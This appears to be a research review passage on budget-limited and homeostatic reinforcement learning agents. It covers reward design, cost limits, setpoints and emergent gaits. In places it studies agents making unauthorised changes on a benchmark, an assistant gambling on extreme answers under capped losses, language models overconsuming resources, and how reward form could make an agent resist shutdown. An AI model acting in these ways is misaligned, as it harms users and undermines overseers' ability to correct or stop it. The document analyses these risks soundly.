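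The 12.8% figure needs some care because it includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests. The right response to these was to ask a question, so any change was a violation, but the benchmark counted the tasks as successful whatever the model did. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. An agent that did nothing would commit no violations on this benchmark and would still have a success rate of 22% because of the ambiguous requests.

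## Agents with a budget that runs down

When an agent's budget can run out and end the episode, the best action depends on how much of the budget is left. When the budget is low, the agent may become very cautious or very reckless, depending mainly on how much of the task remains.

### Why the best action depends on what is left

Suppose the charger is out of service again and the parcel robot has 50 units of charge. A far parcel earns 2 and uses 45 units, while near parcels earn 1 and use 15 units each. If three near parcels are still to come, the robot should leave the far one, because the near ones earn 3 for the same charge. If only one near parcel is still to come, it should take the far one. With 95 units, it could deliver the far parcel and all three near ones. The robot may be in the same spot in all three cases, so a policy based only on its location can't be right in all of them.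 *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) makes the same point about earlier algorithms, which searched only among policies that ignore the remaining budget.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, give an example with a cost limit. A robot can reach its goal by two routes through a hazardous area, and each route on its own stays within the limit. The routes cross, however, and a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing exceeds the limit. Its position doesn't reveal which route it arrived by. The missing information is the running count of unspent budget, written $z_t$ here, which the agent receives as an extra input:

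$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. At $\gamma_c = 1$ the rule is plain subtraction, as with a battery. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, 10 units left after this step cover 10.1 units of cost at the next.

Observing $z_t$ can help even when the limit applies only to the average cost. On a pendulum swing-up task, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had trouble converging, but once it could observe $z_t$, its mean cost almost never exceeded the limit. Sootla and colleagues suggest that an ordinary agent learns about a violation only after the episode, whereas $z_t$ shows at every step how close the agent is to one. They used only three random seeds, and the tasks were simple.

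Other papers use the remaining budget in different ways. *Timing is Everything* (2022) tracks how many times the agent may still take a costly action. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (2023) treats an exhausted budget as a state that the agent cannot leave, so no policy can overspend. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the remaining budget to rule out actions in a policy learned from recorded data. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes the remaining budget in the text that a language-model agent reads.

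### One policy for many budgets

An agent that sees its remaining budget could in principle start with any budget. *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016) introduced the budgeted Markov decision process for this purpose. Its example was an advertiser who has one budget for many customers and needs to know how much an extra dollar spent on each would bring in. Solving a constrained Markov decision process gives the answer for a single limit. Solving the budgeted version gives the best policy and its expected return, $V(s,b)$, for every state $s$ and every budget $b$.

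If the agent takes action $a$, it pays the cost and divides the remainder among the states it might reach next:

$$c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \le b$$

The budget $b_{s'}$ is what the agent may spend on average if it arrives in $s'$. Suppose the robot has a budget of 50 units and the lift works half the time. Ignoring discounting and the cost of the current step, the robot may plan to spend 80 units if the lift works and 20 if it doesn't, even though a battery holding 50 units could not supply 80. Boutilier and Lu consider an average suitable for an advertiser, who can move money between customers, and note that their model can also handle strict budgets.

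They show that $V(s,b)$ never falls as the budget grows and that, if the policy may randomise, each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. The reason is the same as for the robot with two routes. The advertiser can therefore spend each extra dollar wherever it currently earns the most. Without randomisation, the value rises in steps, and the number of steps can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

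This method required a finite list of states and a known model of the environment. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) replaced the exact calculation with a neural network. The network takes the state and the budget as inputs, and the resulting policy chooses both an action and the budget for the next step. During training, the program draws starting budgets evenly from the whole range. This mattered in a maze with a risky, high-reward corridor and a safe, low-reward one. An exploration method based on reward alone ignored the safe corridor, and the policy trained on its data did badly when the budget was small.

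Carrara and colleagues then tried two larger simulations. In one, a telephone system fills in a form by asking the user either to speak, which risks a recognition error, or to type on a keypad, which risks annoying the user into hanging up. Hang-ups count as the cost. In the other, a car earns reward for speed and incurs cost for driving in the oncoming lane. A single budget-conditioned network did almost as well as a baseline that required ten training runs, each with its own fixed multiplier.

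The telephone system kept to every budget, but the car did not. With a budget of zero, it still spent about 10% of its time in the oncoming lane. Carrara and colleagues attributed this to approximations in training that made the network underestimate future costs. A budget that is only an input to the policy cannot stop the car from changing lanes, as an empty battery would.

### Exploring on a limited battery

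When the environment enforces the budget, no policy can exceed it, but learning becomes harder. *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) introduces the tasks Electric Mountain Car, Electric Ant and Electric Half-Cheetah, in which a car or a simulated robot has to reach an unknown destination on one charge. An action $a$ uses $0.1\lVert a \rVert^2$ units of electricity, so doubling the motor commands quadruples consumption. If the agent chooses an action that needs more electricity than remains, the program substitutes one that the remaining charge can power.

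The first method tested rewards the agent for surprise, meaning results that its own model of the world predicted badly. It works well when electricity is unlimited, but its return was much lower on Electric Mountain Car than on the ordinary version. The problem was clearest in a related task, in which the car carries goods and must unload them at the top of the hill. PPO, SAC and the surprise method all unloaded everything low on the slope, so the car had nothing left to deliver when it later reached the top.

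An untrained agent has to try actions before it can know where they are useful. With a depleting resource, the early tries use up the supply, and for the rest of the episode the agent can learn very little about any action that needs it. Wang and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for novelty as the resource ran down:

$$r_t + \beta\, \frac{b_t + \alpha}{B + \alpha}\; n(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $n$ measures surprise, $b_t$ is the remaining resource, $B$ is the starting amount, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are constants. A small $\alpha$ makes the agent protect the resource more. For goods, $\alpha = 0.25B$, so an empty store reduces the weight on novelty from 1 to 0.2. For electricity, $\alpha = 2.5B$, so an empty store reduces it only to 0.71.

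The largest gain came in Delivery Ant, where the four-legged robot has to carry goods. With the new bonus it reached a return of about 11 after 100,000 steps, while none of the other methods got above 5.65 after a million. The resource in this task is goods rather than electricity, but in Electric Ant the full bonus also outperformed versions that lacked either the novelty term or the resource weighting.

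The multiplication seems to be essential. When Wang and colleagues added a separate reward for having resources left, the agents did worse in both Ant tasks, and with goods they barely did better than random. An agent can collect a separate reward by hoarding, but the combined bonus is zero unless the agent also finds something new. A Lagrangian penalty on consumption also did worse, unsurprisingly, because it is meant to stop agents from exceeding the budget, and these environments already made that impossible. The comparisons are from 2022, so they are better evidence of why a limited battery hampers exploration than of which method is best now.

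### Caution and recklessness near zero

Even an agent that has learned everything about its task may behave strangely when its budget is low. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents whose rewards are also their resource, like a trader whose profits and losses go through a single account:

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \max(-b_{t-1},\, R_t)$$

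The episode ends when the budget $b_t$ reaches zero. The maximum prevents the budget from becoming negative, so an agent with 10 units that suffers a loss of 100 loses only 10. The value of taking action $a$ with budget $b$ at step $t$, and acting optimally afterwards, is then

$$q_t(b,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(-b,\, R_a)\big] + \sum_{b'>0} P(b' \mid b,a)\, v_{t+1}(b')$$

where $v_{t+1}(b')$ is the best expected total from the next step onwards. The immediate reward favours gambles, because the agent keeps the whole of any gain but only the first $b$ units of any loss. The sum over future budgets favours safe actions, because it leaves out every case in which the budget reaches zero. An agent that runs out loses everything it could have earned later. Nobody gave the agent a taste for risk or a fear of termination, and both effects follow from maximising expected reward under this rule.

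Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. A satisfied user adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. At zero, the user leaves. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one:

| Action | Possible results | True expected reward | Expected reward with budget 10, one round left |
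|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The cap reduces the loss in the extreme answer's worst result by 90 points, which, at a probability of 5%, adds 4.5 to that answer's expected reward. It reduces the loss in the moderate answer's worst result by only 10 points, which adds 1. The assistant therefore chooses the extreme answer, although the moderate answer is better for the user on average.

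With one round left, the extreme answer is the best choice at any budget below 50. A larger budget lowers the assistant's expected reward, from 9 at a budget of 10 to 8.5 at 20, because the assistant has more to lose. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that extra budget never raises the expected reward in the last round.

The possibility of termination matters more when many rounds remain. Starting from 10, the assistant can ask for more detail 11 times and reach 21, where one dissatisfied reaction no longer ends the conversation. Two extreme answers would take it to 30, but with a chance of almost 10% of losing the user. The careful route takes nine more rounds, each worth about 7, and earns about 6 less. This sacrifices about 69 in reward, which is worthwhile only if the rest of the conversation is worth about 700, or 100 rounds. This rough estimate fits the optimal policies that Jarne Ornia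 and colleagues calculated, in which the agent gives up the risky action between 100 and 200 rounds.

They also derive a general condition under which the agent is certain to prefer the action most likely to keep it going:

$$\Delta p\; \bar v \;\ge\; g + (\bar v - \underline v)$$

$\Delta p$ is the extra chance of surviving the next step, $g$ is the immediate reward the agent gives up, and $\bar v$ and $\underline v$ are the highest and lowest future values among the budgets it might continue with. In a long task, $\bar v$ grows with the number of steps, while the difference between $\bar v$ and $\underline v$ may grow much more slowly, so even a small gain in safety can determine the agent's choice. If the budget is large enough to cover every loss that could still occur, neither effect matters and the agent picks the action with the highest average reward.

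### What the calculations and a small test found

Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated optimal policies for the assistant and two other problems. They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, so the results describe perfect planners rather than agents that learned by trial and error. With a small budget and few rounds, the planners' expected reward was higher than it would be if they always took the action with the best average and never faced termination, because the cap limited their losses. With a small budget and many rounds, it was lower, because they spent a long time on safe actions with low rewards. The same pattern appeared in a randomly generated problem with ten actions.

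The other problem is a choice between a certain gain of 1 and a coin flip for plus or minus 10. The certain gain is safer and better on average, so only the cap can make the coin flip attractive. With a budget of 1 and three rounds, an agent that starts with the coin flip can expect to finish with 6.875, compared with 6.5 if it starts with the certain gain. With ten rounds, it should take the certain gain first.

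Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this game to five language models. When OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were allowed to reason, they chose the coin flip in the three-round game and the certain gain in the ten-round game. When told to answer quickly, they took the certain gain in the three-round game too, as did GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length before answering. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as statistical evidence. Their prompt was also ambiguous. They told the models that they would have to pay \$10 after a loss and that the game would stop if they ran out of money, but not that the debt would be forgiven. The coin flip is the better choice only if it is.

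### Removing the incentive to gamble

Under the capped rule, a larger penalty for the worst result has no effect. An assistant with a budget of 10 loses 10 whether a very dissatisfied user subtracts 100 or 1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose raising the reward for the results of a safer action instead. They prove that a designer can always exclude a bad result this way if some other action shares no possible results with the action that causes it. Asking for more detail meets this condition because it always leaves the user neutral. With one round left and a budget of 10, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user makes asking for more detail the best choice.

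This prevents the disaster, but it also stops the assistant from giving the moderate answer, the one the user would want. The moderate and extreme answers can both satisfy the user, so a bonus for satisfaction helps both. If satisfying the user still earns 10, the designer can make the moderate answer score highest only by giving the assistant a positive reward when the user is dissatisfied, which would be a strange thing to teach it.

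A designer who controls the training reward may have a simpler solution. The program can end the episode when the budget reaches zero and still subtract the full loss at the last step, which restores the values of 1, 7 and 4.5. Bankruptcy limits what a real trader can lose, but the designer of a simulator chooses whether to cap losses. Designers can also cap them by accident. The parcel robot had almost no reason to save charge at step 195 because its reward included no penalty for making somebody fetch it from the fourth floor. Adding that penalty would discourage a reckless last trip.

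Jarne Ornia and colleagues also suggest making the agent plan further ahead. The number of extra steps needed is roughly proportional to the future value at stake divided by the difference in survival chances between the risky and the safe action. If the safe action is only slightly safer, the agent may have to plan very far ahead, which takes more computation. If the task has a real final step, the agent would presumably still go back to gambling near the end.

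Their proofs assume one resource, known probabilities and perfect planning. They show which behaviour the objective favours, but a trained agent may fall short of it. The reckless behaviour seems more likely to go unnoticed in practice, because it appears only when an agent is near the end of both its budget and its task.

### Adjusting to a new budget

Training can also begin with a tighter budget than the one the designer eventually wants. Simmer, a method from Sootla and colleagues, raised the limit gradually, for instance from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, and slowed or reversed the increases if costs ran too high. On Safety Gym tasks, this generally produced fewer unsafe contacts during training than a PID-controlled multiplier alone, with similar returns. It needed more training data because the agent in effect learns a series of policies. It also did not remove the burst of violations at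 the start of training.

A trained agent may also receive a budget that its designer did not choose. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, using agents whose network weights stay fixed after training. The agent adapts to a new task by reading a record of its earlier episodes, and it receives its remaining budget as an input at every step. During training, it learns to imitate a teacher program that explores more aggressively when more budget remains.

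Kwon and colleagues trained one set of agents on records in which every episode started with the largest budget, and another on records with starting budgets drawn from a range. They tested both sets on new tasks with budgets from that range. In DarkRoom, a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, training on varied budgets raised the return, lowered the average cost by about 0.8 and reduced the share of episodes over budget by 8.5 percentage points. It nearly doubled the success rate in two navigation tasks, but also raised costs in one of them, PointGoal. It improved both return and cost consistently only in DarkRoom and HalfCheetah.

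Agents trained on varied budgets still overspent often. Kwon and colleagues therefore added a Lagrange multiplier that changes after every test episode. The higher it is, the less likely the agent is to choose actions with a high predicted cost. The table shows the results with varied training budgets:

| Task | Over budget, no multiplier | Over budget, with multiplier | Final return, no multiplier | Final return, with multiplier |
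|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 22.9% | 18.0% | 0.894 | 0.832 |
| PointGoal | 13.9% | 13.7% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| CarGoal | 20.7% | 16.4% | 0.489 | 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.3% | 15.8% | 206.7 | 218.5 |
| Ant | 35.6% | 18.4% | 350.9 | 286.4 |

In Ant, overruns became about half as frequent but twice as large (12 units on average instead of 6), so the average excess across all episodes hardly changed. The network trained for use with the multiplier exceeded its budget in only 21% of episodes even with the multiplier held at zero, so most of the drop in frequency came from differences between separately trained networks.

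The agents may overspend partly because they imitate their teacher. The teacher went over budget in 5% to 13% of episodes with its stronger controllers and in up to 33% with its weaker ones, and the agents learned from both.

These experiments provide only limited evidence about unfamiliar budgets. The agents trained on the largest starting budget were also tested on smaller ones, and in DarkRoom they overspent more as a result. But they had already seen small remaining budgets in training, late in episodes where the teacher had spent most of its budget. Kwon and colleagues drew every test budget from the training range, and Carrara and colleagues also trained across the range of budgets they cared about. Agents can therefore adjust, imperfectly, to budgets within the range covered in training, but neither study shows what they would do with a budget outside it.

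## Agents rewarded for keeping internal variables stable

Animals keep body temperature and many similar quantities within narrow bounds, which physiologists call homeostasis. Unlike a budget, which causes trouble only when it runs low, these quantities can also be too high. Homeostatic reinforcement learning rewards an agent for this kind of stability. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed the theory in 2011 to explain how animals learn what is worth seeking. Some alignment researchers have since taken an interest in setpoints, the target values for such quantities, because an agent that can have too much of something seems less likely to pursue it without limit.

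### Reward as a reduction in need

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, set out the theory. The agent has an internal state $H_t$, a list of variables $h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t}$ such as stored energy and water, and each variable has a setpoint $h_i^*$. The drive is the distance between the internal state and the setpoints:

$$d(H_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^m\Big)^{1/n}$$

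The constants $m$ and $n$ determine how steeply the drive rises. The reward is the amount by which the drive falls in one step:

$$r_t = d(H_t) - d(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose energy is the only variable and its setpoint is 60. The drive is the squared distance from the setpoint ($m = 2$, $n = 1$), and a meal adds 10 units. The last column shows an ordinary reward of 10 per meal for comparison.

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Homeostatic reward | Ordinary reward |
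|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 900 | 400 | +500 | +10 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | +100 | +10 |
| 55 | 25 | 25 | 0 | +10 |
| 60 | 0 | 100 | −100 | +10 |
| 80 | 400 | 900 | −500 | +10 |

With the ordinary reward, the agent should eat for as long as there is food, and its return grows without bound. The homeostatic agent should stop at 60. Without discounting, its rewards add up to the total fall in drive, so an agent that starts at 30 can earn at most 900, however much food it finds.

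With several variables, one unmet need can reduce the reward for meeting another. When $m = n = 2$, the drive is the straight-line distance from the setpoint. An agent that is 30 units short of energy but has enough water earns a reward of 10 for a meal that supplies 10 units of energy. If it is also 40 units short of water, the same meal reduces the drive only from 50 to 44.7, so the reward is 5.3. Yoshida and colleagues note that animals show such competition between needs.

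### Why the theory needs discounting

An agent rewarded for reducing its drive gains nothing by going hungry on purpose to collect the reward for eating. Suppose it lets its energy fall from 60 to 50, losing 100 in reward, and then eats until it is back to 60, gaining 100. Without discounting, the two cancel. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the later gain is worth only 99, so the agent ends up 1 worse off.

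The same thing happens on every path that ends at the setpoint. Rearranging the discounted sum of rewards gives

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = d(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\, d(H_{t+1})$$

The starting drive $d(H_0)$ is fixed, so the path with the most reward is the one with the smallest total deviation. This is Keramati and Gutkin's central result, and it holds for any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$ the deviation term vanishes, so an agent gets the same total reward whether it reaches its setpoint in three steps or three thousand.

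The factor $1-\gamma$ also makes the incentive weaker than the rewards in the table make it look. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each step's deviation counts for 1% of its size. Adding this reward to the parcel robot's delivery reward would in effect apply the earlier squared penalty with $\kappa = 0.01$.

Because the agent minimises its total deviation from a setpoint over time, it may leave the setpoint deliberately. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which a rise in body temperature helps to fight an infection and so reduces deviation later. They also describe a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin in which a bell warned an agent of approaching cold. The agent learned to shiver at the bell, which raised its temperature before the cold arrived and offset the drop that followed.

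### Nine gridworlds with bounded and unbounded goals

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) presents nine gridworlds based on ideas from biology and economics. Four have setpoints and penalise the agent for having too little or too much food and, in three of them, drink. One of these three adds gold coins, which the agent may collect without limit. Another adds gold and silver with diminishing returns, so the agent does best by collecting some of each. In the sharing task, two agents need a single food tile that only one can use at a time, and each scores points when it lets the other eat. In the sustainability task, food regrows more slowly when little is left. The other three gridworlds are simpler tests of finding food and avoiding danger.

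Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms, PPO, DQN and A2C, each with three network designs, for about a million steps per run and 100 runs per task. The usable map was only five squares by five. The layout changed every episode in one version and stayed the same in the other. The table gives the best average score among the nine combinations of algorithm and network. The scores for random actions and hand-written rules are from the version with changing layouts.

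| Task | Random actions | Best trained, changing layout | Best trained, fixed layout | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.75 | 19.90 |
| Dangerous tiles | −1.15 | 19.81 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Predators | −3.81 | 19.16 | 19.10 | 18.19 |
| Food setpoint | −90.75 | −90.68 | −72.91 | 8.20 |
| Sustainability | 9.04 | 4.67 | 5.88 | 0.64 |
| Food and drink setpoints | −181.76 | −182.10 | −169.57 | 16.12 |
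| The same, with gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −164.60 | 16.73 |
| The same, with gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −166.37 | 16.82 |
| Sharing | −87.45 | −81.79 | −3.64 | 41.50 |

DQN found food almost perfectly when more food was always better. With a setpoint for food, it did no better than random actions when the layout changed, and only somewhat better when the layout stayed the same. Trouble finding food was therefore not the main reason for these poor results, and neither was the difficulty of the task, since simple hand-written rules solved it.

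The scores suggest that some of the agents that simply maximise starved, although Pihlakas expected them to fail these tasks through greed. With a fixed layout, two of the three A2C agents scored exactly −92.75 on the food task, and all three scored exactly twice that, −185.50, when drink was added. GPT-4o-mini, a language model that Pihlakas ran once per task without fine-tuning, got the same two scores with changing layouts. Different agents are unlikely to overeat by exactly the same amount, so they probably ate and drank nothing. Pihlakas does not explain the failures, and a longer or better-tuned training run might have succeeded.

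The sustainability scores are also odd, because random actions scored highest. A random agent takes a while to find the food, and by then the food has spread across the map, so a high score can apparently reflect slowness rather than restraint.

Keeping several variables stable is harder than keeping one stable, because the agent has to divide its time among them. In the gridworld of *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), each resource is abundant in a different area. An agent that stays in one area restores one variable while all the others run down, so it has to keep moving and learn while its needs grow.

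### Language models asked to hold a target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the map in *BioBlue*. They told the language models GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku that each was an agent in a simulation, and asked them at each step how much to consume. After every step, the models received the current levels and their rewards as text. Each model did ten runs of each task, with 100 steps per run.

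Both models usually managed a single setpoint despite random fluctuations in its level. With two independent setpoints, they often regulated both for a while and then consumed far too much of one resource. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their target of 100 for about 40 steps, then overconsumed the second resource, which ended 227 above target. In another run, it consumed 15 units of one resource, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions until it took 325 units in a single step. That resource ended 10,978 above target, and the other ended 3 above.

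The models had a similar problem in a task with two unlimited resources and diminishing returns. They could harvest 10 units per step in total, and the best plan was to balance the two resources. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split but harvested only the first resource from step 11 on, and finished with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. An explicit hint to balance them improved performance but did not prevent every failure.

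BioBlue has no published failure rates, so it is unclear how often this happened. Pihlakas and Kuriakose released the raw logs but chose not to report aggregate scores, because they wanted to illustrate types of failure, not rank models. They selected the runs described above because something went wrong in them. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a summary of the same work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that some runs succeeded to the end, but a model usually did not recover once it had started to fail.

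Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the failures to a runaway optimiser, an agent that maximises one quantity at the expense of everything else. The sequence 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 has a simpler possible explanation, which they also consider: a language model may continue the pattern in its own recent answers instead of responding to the current level. A model trying to maximise consumption could have requested a million units at once, since the supply was unlimited. The model also controlled the other level almost perfectly, which shows that it had not simply lost track of the task.

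BioBlue tested two models on a bounded goal described in text, without training them on the homeostatic reward. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models. But they show that an agent can receive a bounded reward, regulate itself correctly for about 40 steps and still finish at more than three times its target. A test of ten or twenty steps would have missed that failure.

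### When homeostatic agents share food

An agent with a setpoint for its own energy stops eating when it has had enough. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used two simulated agents to test whether such an agent would then leave the rest for others, or even hand it over. The setup was inspired by experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh.

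Only one agent, the possessor, can reach the food. At each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy becomes low with probability 0.1 per step unless the agent gets food. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. The possessor trained with PPO under four conditions:

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive added to its own | Result |
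|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | yes | no | rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | no | yes | passed food often, needed or not |
| Full empathy | yes | yes | passed food mainly when the partner was low |

In the last two conditions, the possessor's drive was its own plus half of its partner's:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\, D_{\text{partner}}$$

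In twenty training runs per condition, episodes became long only with the added term. Without that term, information about the partner's need made no difference.

The drive is about 3.00 when energy is low and 0.05 when it is high, a difference of 2.94. If the possessor has high energy and passes the food, it has a 10% risk of dropping to low energy, which lowers its reward by 0.29 on average. Without the added term, it gets nothing in return, so eating is always better, even when it is already full. With the term, feeding a hungry partner gives it a reward of 1.47, half of 2.94. Looking one step ahead, any weight above 0.1 would make the possessor share. If both agents are hungry, the possessor should eat first, because its own meal gives it twice the reward.

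*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports the same pattern in two tasks where agents move around. In one, the possessor has to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. In the other, both agents roam a field, and an agent whose energy falls too low can't move until the other agent feeds it. Coupled agents learned to collect food and bring it to an immobile partner. Uncoupled agents did not help, even though the episode ended if the partner starved.

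Yoshida and Man therefore built in the willingness to share, as they acknowledge, and they conclude that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis. The agents learned how to act on that willingness, including through the rescue trips and the selective feeding. In the 2025 version, they also had to infer the partner's energy from an outward signal, a kind of facial expression made of five numbers. The possessor learned to read this signal from how its own expressions related to its own energy. Prosocial behaviour emerged as its readings improved, though the added term was still needed to motivate the possessor to help.

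### Does a setpoint make an agent moderate?

Pihlakas and colleagues argue that rewarding an agent for keeping internal variables stable should help constrain its behaviour. An agent with an open-ended goal always gains from getting more of what it pursues, whereas an agent with a setpoint does worse at its own goal if it overshoots. This lowers the stakes of each goal and reduces the incentive for extreme behaviour.

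The squared drive supports part of this argument. An agent with 30 units of energy and a setpoint of 60 earns a reward of 500 for a guaranteed gain of 10 units. A coin flip between nothing and 20 units earns 0 or 800, which averages 400, so the agent prefers the guaranteed gain. Each additional unit also earns less as the agent approaches the setpoint, and the agent gains nothing from having more energy for its own sake.

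But a limit on the quantity does not limit what the agent will do to control it. For any variable $b$ with setpoint $b^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b - b^*)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[b] - b^*\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)$$

An agent whose battery is exactly right on average still gains by making it more predictable. Suppose the parcel robot's battery ends each shift at its setpoint of 60, except for a 1% chance that another robot is using the dock and the battery runs flat. The expected squared deviation is 36. If the penalty applies once per shift with $\kappa = 0.01$, removing the risk is worth 0.36 of a parcel. The robot would not give up a delivery for that, but it would park across the dock to keep other robots out if doing so had no other effect on its reward. The setpoint limits how much the robot will sacrifice for security, but it does not discourage harms that the reward leaves out.

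Uncertainty about whether the goal has been met has a similar effect. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so another check always has some value, and a sufficiently capable machine might use enormous resources on checking. Both the gridworlds and BioBlue use a target range instead of a single point, which removes the incentive to correct small fluctuations. The agent still has an incentive to guard against a rare large deviation and to make sure that the level really is within range.

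In the food-sharing experiments, for example, the coupled possessor fed its partner far more often than necessary when it couldn't see the partner's energy, because too little food did harm but extra food didn't. Seeing the partner's energy made it more selective, even though its setpoint and the weight on its partner stayed the same. The shivering agent likewise acted before anything was wrong. Neither agent had a drastic option, such as hoarding the food or disabling the source of the cold, so these experiments can't show whether a setpoint would have restrained it.

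Whether an agent resists shutdown can depend on the exact form of its reward. In the discounting formula, an agent already at its setpoint has a starting drive of zero, so its future rewards can only add up to zero or less. If being switched off ends the episode with no further reward, the agent loses nothing by it and may even prefer it to the deviations ahead. This could help explain why the uncoupled possessors let episodes end early. An agent far from its setpoint still has reward to collect, so it would have a reason to resist until it had recovered. A bonus of 1 for every step spent near the setpoint would instead give the agent a reason to resist shutdown at all times, although the target would be the same. The off-switch gridworld that Turner and colleagues used for side-effect penalties would be a simple place to compare the two rewards.

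## Whether resource costs produce more intelligent behaviour

Designers usually add costs and budgets to constrain an agent. Some researchers argue that limits on energy, memory or computation can also lead an agent to develop useful structure that nobody specified, such as an efficient way of walking or the ability to predict what comes next. Patel, Acerbi and Pouget (2020), in *Dynamic allocation of limited memory resources in reinforcement learning*, write that limited resources force an agent to generalise and to prioritise some memories over others. In several experiments, agents developed new structure under a cost. Whether that structure makes them more intelligent is harder to show, and depends partly on how intelligence is defined.

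### Limits in definitions of intelligence

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, explain human thinking as the best use of limited time and computing power. On this view, a good mental shortcut gives the best results after subtracting a penalty for the time and computing power it uses. A fixed penalty on the parcel robot's battery use has the same form. The theory explains why a limited mind would take shortcuts, but it doesn't imply that the mind would do worse with more resources.

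The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, a program with unlimited time and memory that worked out every consequence of every action would not be intelligent, however well it performed.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence by performance across environments:

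$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. The formula doesn't include the agent's use of resources. A limit therefore can't raise the highest possible score, although it may help training find a better policy, as it seems to have done for some of the simulated robots.

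Under Wang's definition, an agent shows intelligence simply by coping well with a tight budget. The claim that resource costs make agents more intelligent is easier to test with a measure like Legg and Hutter's, under which saving resources raises an agent's score only if it helps the agent do its tasks.

### Gaits that nobody programmed

Horses walk, trot and gallop at different speeds, and in 1981 Hoyt and Taylor explained these changes as a way to save energy. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether a four-legged robot would discover a similar pattern. They trained one policy in simulation for each of three target speeds, with the same reward coefficients each time:

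$$r = -20\,|v_x - v^*| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,\tau^{\top}\dot q + 20\,v^*$$

The first three terms penalise moving at a speed other than the target $v^*$, drifting sideways and turning. The fourth penalises mechanical power, which is the torque at each joint multiplied by the joint's speed and added up over 12 joints. The last is a bonus for every step without a fall. Nothing in the reward concerns the order in which the feet touch the ground, but a different gait emerged at each speed:

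| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre, learned gait | Energy per metre, programmed gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The programmed controller isn't designed to save energy, so it is easy to beat. Running programmed versions of all three gaits at many speeds was a better check. Each gait used the least energy only within its own range of speeds, and training had found the right one for each target speed. The gaits also worked on a physical robot. When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, the simulated robot tapped its feet rapidly at every speed.

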